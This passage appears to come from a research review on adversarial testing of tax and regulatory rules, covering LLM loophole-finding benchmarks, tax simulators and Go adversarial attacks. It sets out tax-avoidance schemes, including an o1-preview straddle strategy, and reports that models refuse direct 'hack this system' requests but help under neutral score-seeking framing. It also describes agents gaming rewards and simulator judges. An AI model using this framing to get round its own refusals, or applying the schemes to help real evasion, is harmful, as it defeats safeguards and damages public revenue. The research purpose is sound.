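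Bhattacharya (2025), in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, rebuilt the contest with two language-model agents. A planner designs transactions that reduce both tax and suspicion, and an auditor writes patterns for detecting tax avoidance. The planner consistently found the iBOB scheme and also found variants more effective than those already known. The auditor's patterns became more specific in response, and the two sides again oscillated.

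The variants are the more interesting result, because a language model may have learned about iBOB from published descriptions during training. They still need checking by tax lawyers, since a scheme that works in the simulator may exploit a gap in its version of the law. Other researchers start from the legal texts themselves, as Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) do in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*

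STEALTH also assumes an honest auditor. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) simulates citizens who can evade tax and regulators who can take bribes to ignore it, with both groups changing their behaviour over time. Higher penalties, better pay for regulators and crackdowns on corrupt ones all reduced evasion. The researchers say the model still needs empirical validation. Testers can add bribery to their threat model, since an adversary that can bribe the auditor does not need a clever scheme.

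### A tax schedule that learns with its taxpayers

STEALTH changes what auditors look for but not tax rates. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to train both a planner that sets tax rates and the taxpayers who respond to them, together. These taxpayers cannot hide income, so there is nothing to audit.

The taxpayers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money in a small simulated world. Some earn more per house than others. Each taxpayer is rewarded for income after tax and penalized for work, and each extra coin adds less reward the richer the taxpayer is. A simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets marginal tax rates for seven income brackets. Each rate applies only to income within its bracket. At the end of the year, the taxpayers receive equal shares of the revenue.

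In one set of runs, the planner's objective was to maximise the product of equality and total income. In another, it was to maximise the taxpayers' average wellbeing, with more weight given to those with lower incomes.

Training the taxpayers and the planner together is unstable, because every change in the tax rates changes which behaviour is profitable. Early in training, high random taxes can also teach the taxpayers that work is pointless. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the penalty for effort first and taxes later, and trained the taxpayers under many random tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. Even so, the planner's results swung widely before they improved.

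The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

marginal rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the weight society gives to people above a certain income, and *a* describes how incomes are distributed at that level. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy where each taxpayer makes one decision, the learned schedule closely matched Saez's.

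In the simulated world with four taxpayers, the learned schedule beat Saez's formula by 8% on weighted wellbeing and 12% on equality times income. With ten taxpayers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

Saez's formula does worse there because it treats taxpayers' decisions as independent. When the planner raised the tax on the best builder, that builder bought less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the poorer agents who sold them. A standard statistical estimate of the elasticity was 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 cuts the recommended rate from 26% to 9%. Zheng and colleagues used the value of about 3 in their comparison, so the learned schedule's advantage doesn't come from a poor estimate of elasticity.

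A ranking of tax schedules also depends on the planner's goal. Saez's formula always beat a simplified US federal schedule on weighted wellbeing but often lost to it on equality times income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the AI Economist's ranking assumes people won't respond in ways that the simulation leaves out. Such responses include hiding income and moving abroad.

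### Income timing

The taxpayers also learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming to distinguish it from evasion, because the taxpayers still report all their income. Suppose a taxpayer earns 200 over two years, and each year's income is taxed separately:

| Tax schedule | Total tax on 100 each year | Total tax on 0, then 200 |
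|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 100, then 10% | 80 | 50 |
| 10% up to 100, then 40% | 20 | 50 |

Uneven earnings save tax only under the first schedule, because its rate drops as income rises. Wherever a schedule has a drop like this, a taxpayer with income near the drop can save by alternating between a higher and a lower income. A designer can therefore spot the loophole without training an adversary. Taxing average income over several years would close it.

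The simulation results match this arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues saw income shifting under the learned schedule and Saez's, both of which had lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the US schedule, where rates only rise. High earners learned to shift their income because it increased their reward, without being programmed to do so.

The learned schedule still produced the best overall results, so an exploit doesn't always make a rule worse than the alternatives. The planner had trained with taxpayers who shifted their income, so its rates already reflected the lost revenue. A stronger test would freeze the schedule and train new taxpayers against it, some with extra options, such as splitting income between two identities.

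An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested a learned schedule on people recruited online, who earned real money in a simplified version of the game with trading turned off. The researchers cut the income brackets to a third of their original size because people earned less than the trained agents. The learned schedule scored significantly higher than no tax on equality times income, and roughly the same as the Saez and US schedules. It scored higher than all three on weighted wellbeing.

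People also blocked one another's access to resources and trapped one another in corners, which the trained agents had not done. The lack of trade may partly explain this behavior. The tax schedule held up in this experiment, but testing it only on taxpayers trained in simulation would not have revealed these tactics.

### Language-model tax planners

Later systems replace the trained networks with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 100 workers with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. Each worker is a language model that chooses how many hours to work. Another model, the planner, adjusts the tax rates based on how earlier schedules performed. Both learn from records in their prompts, without any change to their weights.

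With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised the study's measure of social welfare by 93% over the actual US rates, and a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. Saez's approach did better in both of the study's direct comparisons, although Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez's solutions. They found those Saez schedules by starting from the planner's schedule and improving it, so the comparison mainly measures how much the planner's schedule could still be improved.

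They also varied the length of the tax year. The planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it could change taxes every 8 steps and 90% when it had to wait 128. Doubling the wait to 256 steps made no further difference. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new rates, so a planner that changed them sooner was judging each schedule by behaviour that was still changing. A tester who scores a patched audit rule before the adversary has adapted to it would make the same mistake.

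*TaxAgent* (2025) also used a language model to set taxes, and reports that this produced the best social outcome of the four tax systems it tested, including Saez's. Neither study tests its planner against an adversary trained to defeat the tax schedule. Karten and colleagues' workers can't hide income, so their results are of little use for judging enforcement.

Karten and colleagues saw exploitation when they let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into the job and kept their wellbeing high, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. This broke no rule, since each election went to the candidate with the most votes.

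## Loopholes in written regulations

STEALTH could search for tax schemes because its designers had already programmed partnership tax law by hand. Most rules exist only as text, which gives an adversary no feedback on its moves. Researchers can supply that feedback by having a language model act as the institution that applies the rule, or by translating the rule into code. People can also look for loopholes without either, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) does for the EU's AI Act.

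### From a text to a training environment

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used a language model as the institution. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated environments in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Each has five parts:

1. The text of the rule, with some background and the adversary's role and task.
2. A list of actions that the simulation recognises.
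3. The dynamics, which set the starting conditions and the likely effects of each action.
4. A scoring rubric. In a social media environment, for instance, the adversary earns 1 point per thousand views and loses 10 if the platform removes its content.
5. A list of patches, which grows during training.

The adversary sees the text, the rubric and the patches, but not the actions or the dynamics, so it can't try combinations of listed actions. It writes a plan in ordinary language. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then works out which actions the plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. The instructions ask for a high score but not for a loophole.

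The adversary is Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model that trains for ten rounds and writes six plans in each. A plan that violates a patch or makes no sense gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus a number from 0 to 1 for its rank within the round.

The expense example shows the effect. Suppose the best plan so far split a false claim of 150 in two, and a patch now forbids any account to claim more than 100 in total. With evenly spaced ranks, a round of four plans would earn these rewards:

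| Plan | Score | Points for score against the record | Points for rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two false claims of 75 from one account | Breaks the patch | None | None | 0 |
| Honest claims only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One false claim of 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| False claims of 100 from each of two accounts | 200 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The average here is 0.875, so the adversary moves away from honest claims, although nobody told it to cheat. Gemini then turns the successful plan into a new patch, and the next round starts with a stricter rule.

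### Recovering historical patches

In 32 of the environments, Liu and colleagues started from real rules with loopholes that were later closed. One is the US rule on when company insiders may trade their own shares. Another concerns the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its liabilities into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy. The researchers removed the later amendments from each rule and kept them as an answer key.

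Another 20 environments are synthetic. GPT-5.1 wrote them from a human example, building each around one or two of ten known types of loophole, such as thresholds that people can stay just below. Human annotators then refined them. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, with the same underlying rules but settings such as a magical academy.

The main measure is recall, the share of patches in the answer key that close a loophole used by at least one of the adversary's plans. Precision is the share of plans that match any patch in the key. Gemini judges whether a plan matches a patch. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, allowing each method 60 plans. All figures are percentages.

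| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of sampling, no patches | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with new patches | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning had the highest recall on the historical rules, but the untrained model came within 7.5 points by only writing 60 plans. Evolutionary search was slightly ahead on the synthetic rules. On the fictional rules, the untrained model beat the trained one by 8.5 points. Averaged over all 72 environments, recall was 56.1% for reinforcement learning, 54.8% for evolutionary search and 53.0% for one pass of sampling. These averages have no margins of error, so it is unclear whether such small differences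 would appear again in a second run.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the way each artificial environment concentrates its weaknesses around a planted loophole, so a search soon runs out of new ones to find. Real rules have several weak points, so a search that keeps adapting does better. That could explain why the methods perform more similarly on the artificial rules, but it doesn't explain why training did worse than no training on the fictional ones.

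An adversary can also reach high recall with few separate discoveries, because one plan can match several patches. On the historical rules, the trained adversary's first successful plan matched 44% of the answer key on average. In an airline environment, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It combined several tricks, including hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover.

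The researchers repeated the historical test with four other models, and recall ranged from 46% to 52%. All four found real loopholes but scored below the untrained Qwen3-30B. Without an untrained baseline for each model, the results don't show how much training contributed.

### Penalties and accumulated patches

Larger penalties, which might be a regulator's first response to a loophole, delayed the first successful plan but barely changed recall when Liu and colleagues multiplied every deduction in the historical rubrics by factors from 0 to 20. One reason is that a penalty can't deter a plan that never triggers it. A high enough cost did stop the spoofing trader in the earlier grid model, but that trader paid the cost every time it spoofed.

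The reward design may be another reason. Training rewards a plan for its rank rather than its score, so in the expense example the last plan would get a reward of 2 whether it scored 200 or 2,000. A heavier penalty changes the reward only if it reorders the plans or keeps one from beating the record. An adversary rewarded for the amount of money might respond more strongly to fines.

Changes to the training process did little better. In three environments where the adversary's average recall had been 0.70, making its writing much less random lowered recall to 0.57. Other standard constraints on training left recall between 0.63 and 0.73.

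The researchers also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical environments. Scores peaked early in most of them, but the adversary kept finding new loopholes, reaching 12 in the basketball salary rules and 65 in the airline ticket rules. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans adapted to the wording of the patches but used the same underlying trick. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that banned a visible way of scoring points but not the mechanism behind it. For example, a patch that forbids splitting an expense claim in two still allows the adversary to split it in three.

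The patches had some effect. In four of the five environments, no plan passed in the final round, and in the fifth about one in six did. But six plans are too few to show that a rule has become safe. A rule with up to 58 patches may also block a good deal of honest behaviour, which the experiment did not measure.

Asking the adversary to review its own loopholes didn't work well either. When Liu and colleagues asked the model whether they were exploitative, it flagged 37% of them on average. It was more reliable when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, and tended to miss loopholes that came from vague procedures or from interactions between several institutions. Models often refused a direct request to "hack this system" but almost never refused to seek a high score. Testers and people who want to use the loopholes can therefore both get a model to cooperate by giving it neutral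 instructions.

### Memory or discovery

The historical loopholes were public long before the experiment. Liu and colleagues collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kinds of text that language models are trained on. The airline plan resembles online travel advice. It recommends buying hidden-city tickets, carrying only hand luggage so that no suitcase continues to the final destination, and browsing in incognito mode. The adversary may have generated some of this plan independently, but all of it could also have come from its training data.

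The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking case, the drug-patent environment. The first patch there closed a loophole that let drug companies delay cheaper competitors with repeated 30-month stays, which Congress had limited in 2003. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as the model following the real order of reform and then going beyond it, though they call the ordering a tendency, not a guarantee. The unpassed bills are also public, however, so a model that had read about the whole debate could produce the same sequence.

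A useful control would be to ask the untrained model directly for loopholes and compare its answers with the key. The researchers did ask models directly, but they used the answers only to measure how often the models refused.

The fictional environments partly control for prior knowledge, because the model can't have read about the rules of an invented magical academy. Every method still found at least half the patches there. But the loopholes belong to familiar types, so the model may only have recognised known tricks in an unfamiliar setting. The untrained model also did best on this set, so the result is poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates the ability.

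A transfer test gives better evidence that training helps. An adversary trained only on the historical rules beat adversaries trained directly on the synthetic and fictional ones by more than 15 points on each set. It had apparently learned something that carried over to new rules. The size of the gain is less certain, because the figure is for the best of several saved stages of training, and choosing that stage after seeing the test results favours the transferred model.

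Liu and colleagues also report a novelty rate, the share of distinct plans that match no patch in the key. For reinforcement learning, it was 12.8% on the historical rules, 34.2% on the synthetic ones and 32.6% on the fictional ones. But an unmatched plan raises the novelty rate and lowers precision whether it is a new loophole, an old one missing from the key, or a plan that would fail.

Gemini rated the plans' feasibility from 1 to 4, and the averages were 2.8 for historical rules, 2.2 for synthetic and 1.9 for fictional. The two sets with the most "novel" plans also had the lowest average feasibility. No lawyer confirmed any of the novel plans, and the researchers say that experts would have to check them before anyone acted on them.

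A model can rely on memory when the aim is to check a draft rule for known tricks. For example, a list that included hidden-city ticketing would help an official writing a new airline rule. But a recall of 61% on rules with well-known loopholes doesn't measure how many unknown ones the search would find. Testers could measure that by using rules whose loopholes became public only after the model's training data ended.

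### Checks on the judge and the simulator

Gemini simulated the institutions, wrote the patches and judged the matches, so its errors could affect every result. Liu and colleagues had two people label 100 pairs of plans and patches. The two agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's judgment matched the final label on 93, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In three of the seven errors, Gemini counted the adversary's plan as exploiting a loophole when it did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

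Annotators also checked whether the simulator had correctly identified the actions in 64 plans. They accepted 89.8% of its readings overall. On the 46 plans in which it had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted the reading 74% of the time. This test covers only the reading of plans. The responses that the dynamics predict from airlines, courts and regulators have not been checked against real behavior.

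An adversary might also learn which plans Gemini, the simulator, favors instead of which plans the rule permits. The researchers showed the policy model 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and it tended to pick whichever plan came first. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the loopholes don't depend on the simulator's preferences. But reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that the model can't identify when asked, so the policy may still have learned to exploit those preferences. Scoring the finished plans with a different model as the simulator would be a more direct check.

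The researchers describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage. They did not test closed frontier models or agents that can use tools.

### Tax strategies graded by an expert

Blair-Stanek and colleagues had a tax-law expert grade the loopholes that models proposed. They started from 36 known US tax strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Turning each public description into a complete strategy took at least nine hours of expert work. The researchers then gave models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy from scratch. The method used no simulator, training or repeated search.

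OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so in 7. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. A strategy could earn full marks without matching the known one, as long as it worked legally and made commercial sense.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains what the other loses. For example, a taxpayer who owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing side at a loss of 100 gets 90 of the loss. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share is 10%, and the fund sells the winning side at a gain of 100. The taxpayer reports only 10 of the gain and has a net loss of 80 to deduct, even though the fund broke even. Both sales fall in the same tax year, which avoids the law's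 restrictions on straddles.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, tax-authority documents and other sources for this strategy and found no earlier description. That makes it a stronger case of discovery than any unmatched plan in SocioHack, although private tax advice might contain the same idea. They also argue that memory played a limited role overall, because the public sources leave out important details and models that had memorised the 36 strategies would have reproduced more of them. In a separate test, newer models had to fill in one missing step of a known strategy, and the best result was full marks on only slightly over half the steps.

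Expert grading is expensive, since many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, but models were a poor substitute. Their grades for whole strategies had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 would mean the same order. They also accepted many strategies that the researchers had deliberately broken. After one step in each of the 36 known strategies was changed so that it could not work, Claude 4 still rated 20 of them viable and o3 rated 12 viable. A tester who uses a model to filter an adversary's plans would probably keep many that fail.

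### Rules translated into code

If a rule exists as code, a program can compute the consequences of a plan without relying on a model's judgment. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translated selected company and tax laws from several countries into Prolog, a language for logical rules. A simulated multinational could set up subsidiaries and license or transfer a patent between them. A search program generated many corporate structures and calculated each one's profit after tax.

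The researchers compared structures that did business in the same countries, so large differences in profit had to come from the legal arrangements. Profits fell in sharp steps. The most profitable group used two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times per structure, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program looked for the ownership and licensing pattern behind the high profits and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which then licensed it to others.

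That is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020. Fratrič and colleagues chose the laws with this scheme in mind, so the result is a rediscovery, like STEALTH's. They checked it against the known scheme and report no outside legal review. The learned description had a precision of 83%, and the reported overall score implies that it covered only about two-thirds of the high-profit structures.

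Code can also show exactly where a rule contradicts itself. US law lets people who sell their home keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free, or $500,000 for a couple. Those who have to move before living there for two years may get a proportionate share of that limit. Suppose the husband meets the two-year test but the wife has lived there for only 12 months. One reading adds their separate limits, $250,000 and $125,000, for a total of $375,000. The other halves the couple's joint limit, which gives $250,000. The statute says to use "whichever is applicable" without specifying which one applies.

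*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) encoded both readings in Prolog and varied how far one spouse fell short. The readings gave different results at every month from 1 to 23 and the same result from month 24 on. The gap was largest at one month, when the first reading allowed nearly $240,000 more. GPT-4o, working from the text, found the conflict with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted the ambiguous phrase.

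The program's first version encoded only one of the readings, so it could not have found any conflict between them. Yadamsuren and colleagues corrected this and three other major errors by comparing their code with an earlier program by the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky. They then confirmed that the two programs gave matching results, but this check is weaker than it would have been if they had written theirs without consulting hers.

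Tax regulations have since adopted the first reading. Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, argues that software should implement the law as the authorities have resolved it, and that programming languages for law should make such conflicts hard to encode. This makes sense for software that prepares tax returns, but a tester looking for loopholes needs code that still contains both readings, because otherwise an adversary can't exploit the conflict between them.

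Translation is becoming easier. In 2025, Fratrič and colleagues called it their main bottleneck because even large language models made too many mistakes. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) has since used models to translate 26 US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code. The system compares every line of a completed tax return with the correct answer and rewrites the code for any line that is wrong. With GPT-6, it then correctly calculated all 51 returns in a separate test.

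Code of this kind also allows proofs, which offer a certainty that a simulator like SocioHack's can't. For 50 randomly chosen lines, Han and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's translation with the reference version. The agent proved that the two versions always gave the same answer for 43 lines, and it found inputs that produced different answers for the other seven. Six of those differences were the model's mistakes, and one was an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

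Tax forms tell ordinary taxpayers how to calculate what they owe, but they leave out much of the law that a scheme like iBOB exploits, including any test of whether a deal has a business purpose. Even within the forms, the 51 returns exercised only about 73% of the branches, the alternative paths the code can take. An adversary would look for the remaining branches, which an honest taxpayer may never reach.

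Two careful translations of the same law can also differ in meaning. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into yes-or-no logic, then used a solver to list every combination of facts for which two versions gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare differed on at least one combination. The number of differences had almost nothing to do with how much of the two translations' structure matched.

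Some of the disagreements were plain errors, while others reflected real disputes. In one case, four models' versions of the AI Act prohibited a police system that sorts people by race from their faces, and four allowed it, depending on whether an exception for law enforcement applied only to lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause. An adversary trained on one of the permissive versions could report a loophole that a court would say doesn't exist.

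A tester can reduce this risk by running each exploit through several translations and sending a lawyer any cases where the translations disagree. Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, because models can share a mistake. Vernie and Grabmair found two models that misread the same consumer-protection clause in the same way, so comparing their translations would not have exposed the error.

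## Repairing a rule and testing it again

An exploit shows a designer what to change in a rule, but testing the change properly requires a new search for attacks on the revised rule. Replaying the old attack is a weak test because it follows a fixed script and can't adapt to the revision, so almost any targeted patch will pass.

### The retest procedure

1. Record the old exploit's gain, the search budget that found it, and how honest agents did under the old rule.
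2. Patch the rule and replay the old attack. If it still works, the patch has already failed.
3. Freeze the patched rule.
4. Train fresh adversaries against it from several starting points, with at least the original budget.
5. Compare the highest gain among them with the old exploit's gain.
6. Run honest agents under the patched rule and measure what it costs them.

Suppose an adversary in the expense example has two accounts and can file two claims from each. While the company audits only claims above 100, the adversary's best response is to file four false claims of 100. The company then starts auditing every account whose claims total more than 100. As before, assume that the company audits 5 of every 100 honest claims under the old rule and 20 under the new one.

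| Test | Old rule | Patched rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the old attack | 400 | 0 |
| Gain from the best fresh attack | 400 | 200 |
| Honest claims audited, per hundred | 5 | 20 |

The fresh attack, in which each account makes one claim of 100, shows that the patch solved only half of the problem, although the replay suggested that it had solved all of it. The patch also quadrupled the number of audits of honest claims.

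*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed most of this procedure with a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. An adversary learned to fool the network and succeeded 91.2% of the time. After the researchers retrained the network on such attacks, the same adversary succeeded 16.2% of the time. They then trained a new adversary from scratch, and it found a weak point that the first had never used. The retraining also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

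Two controls make the results easier to interpret. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) set attacking and defending programs against each other for eight generations. In tests on a walking robot, it also ran the attacks without the defence and the defence without the attacks. The first control identifies attacks that would have failed anyway, so that the defence isn't credited with stopping them. The second measures how much the defence reduces the robot's performance when nobody is attacking.

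In generations five and six of one run, the attackers began to target the new defence. A patched rule can be exploited in the same way. For example, if the company suspends any account with a suspicious claim, an adversary might try to get a rival suspended. The retest therefore has to let the adversary use whatever the patch adds.

### The Go programs, 2022 to 2024

The clearest series of repairs and retests comes from attacks on KataGo, the strongest freely available program for playing Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. A late-2023 version played at a superhuman level with only 64 visits per move.

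In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games when the two played again.

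A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. Both adversaries lost to human amateurs, so they had learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than to play Go well.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of that work.

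| Defence | Old attack's win rate | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 100% without search; 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 |
| More of the same, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Positions from newer attacks added, to May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 | 90%, falling to 42% at 65,536 |
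| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

Every defence stopped the old attack completely or nearly so, but new adversaries beat them all. The new attacks often took little computing power. In one comparison, further training raised the old adversary's success rate from 0% to 92% using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

Most adversaries trained onward from a finished ring attacker found another version of the ring attack. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started one from an early copy instead, and it discovered that KataGo would give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

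In the nine-round experiment, the program and the adversary took turns training against each other. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat. But the ninth adversary beat all of those programs, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training. A tester who stopped at round five would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

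More search did not reliably protect the final program. It cut a separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The first ring attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, and none of the later ones came close to that against a hardened program. Defending against a known attack also took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so most of the computing budget for this kind of work should go to finding attacks.

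The first repair was a written rule banning early passing. The trick never worked again, so the next adversary had to find a new one. The later repairs instead tried to teach a neural network about rings through examples. The network learned the rings it had seen but not the general idea, which human novices pick up easily. This is encouraging for designers of written rules, who can state a general principle directly. But a written patch can be as narrow as a training example. The regulatory patches, for instance, banned one visible way of scoring points and left the underlying trick intact.

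### Go results since 2025

Newer work has changed the networks more than the tests. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined KataGo's usual network, which concentrates on local patterns, with transformer layers that connect distant parts of the board. The original ring attacker won 70.44% of games against a conventional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. Neither network had trained on ring attacks, so the improvement came from the design rather than memorised examples. But the 720 games all began from 24 recorded openings, and the attacker had learned to beat KataGo, not the hybrid, so the test counts as a replay under the procedure above.

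The KataGo project began moving its main training run to transformer networks in August 2026. In its announcements, the project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient but reports no retest against adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to a new adversary, so the new networks' greater strength is no reason to assume the weakness is gone.

Tseng and colleagues suggested a more promising defence, policy-space response oracles, which trains against a mixture of earlier opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this method and league training in a two-player game. Nearly all the resulting agents were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a new exploiter eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

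### Constitutions that evolve against each other

A designer can have a language model rewrite both the rules and the attack, instead of patching and retesting by hand. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with constitutions, lists of plain-language rules that agents follow in order of priority.

Six agents play 20 rounds and start with 100 units each. In each round, an agent can pay into a shared pot, pay to punish another agent, send a message or rest. The program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among the six, so an agent gets back only 0.25 (1.5/6) of each unit it pays in. Everybody gains if everybody pays, but each agent does better by letting the others pay.

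Three Blue agents began with rules such as "contribute at least 60%" and "punish free-riders". Three Red agents began with rules to contribute little while announcing that they would contribute a lot. In each of 30 generations, a language model rewrote Blue's constitution, then Red's, keeping versions that scored well against the current opponent. The models' weights did not change.

Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Red caught up by generation 18, and the two scores stayed nearly equal after that. Runs with three other multipliers, from 1.2 to 3, gave similar results. Kumar and colleagues explain that Blue had to learn to punish, and Red had to learn to contribute to avoid punishment.

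The scoring formula suggests a simpler explanation:

score = 0.5 × use of the pot + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × free-riding within the faction

Nobody can die in this game, so survival is always 1 and the highest possible score is 0.8. Both sides finished close to that maximum. Reported scores in a side experiment reached 0.823, so the program may not have followed the formula exactly. The formula has no term for the money an agent keeps, and it subtracts points for free-riding. It therefore rewarded Red for cooperating whether or not Blue punished it.

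When the researchers rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, Blue averaged 0.198 over the 21 usable generations, so near-parity in the main run is weak evidence that Blue's constitution can withstand an adversary. Kumar and colleagues say that they have not tested whether constitutions evolved this way are more robust than others. To do so, they would need to freeze the final Blue constitution and evolve a fresh Red against it.

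### How many games each candidate plays

Kumar and colleagues also found that an attacker can get worse as the search continues. This happened in a second game, where agents on a grid gather materials, build, steal and fight. Blue's constitution stayed fixed, and Red's fitness was one minus Blue's score.

| Games per candidate | Generations | Red's best fitness | Red's final fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
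| 2 | 30 | 0.871 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.917 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.873 | 0.825 |

With two games per candidate, Red found a strong attack and then lost it. Its rules gradually called for more productive work that earned it nothing. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to noisy scores combined with the language model's tendency to write helpful rules.

When each attack plays only a few games, noise can make the worse one look better. Suppose one attack is better than another by 0.1 on average, and results vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each attack plays two games, the worse one gets the higher average about 31% of the time. This falls to 21% with five games each and 6% with twenty. Over 30 generations, a few such mistakes are enough to lose a good attack, especially if the model tends to favor other attacks.

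Each row of the table comes from a single run, so five games may not always be enough. Either way, a retest should keep a hall of fame of past attackers and score the finalists again in new games.

Even the better search did worse than a 20-line hand-written script that walked up to the nearest opponent and struck. The script eliminated every Blue agent by turn 8, for a perfect fitness of 1. Scripted attackers are therefore still worth including in a retest, to check whether the search has found the obvious attacks.

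### What stricter rules cost honest agents

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated markets with honest, opportunistic and hostile agents under different rules. They measured welfare by the agents' payoffs, and toxicity by the average estimated probability that an accepted interaction was harmful. Welfare was 40.2% lower under strict governance than without governance (108.50 versus 181.38), while toxicity was 0.300 in both cases.

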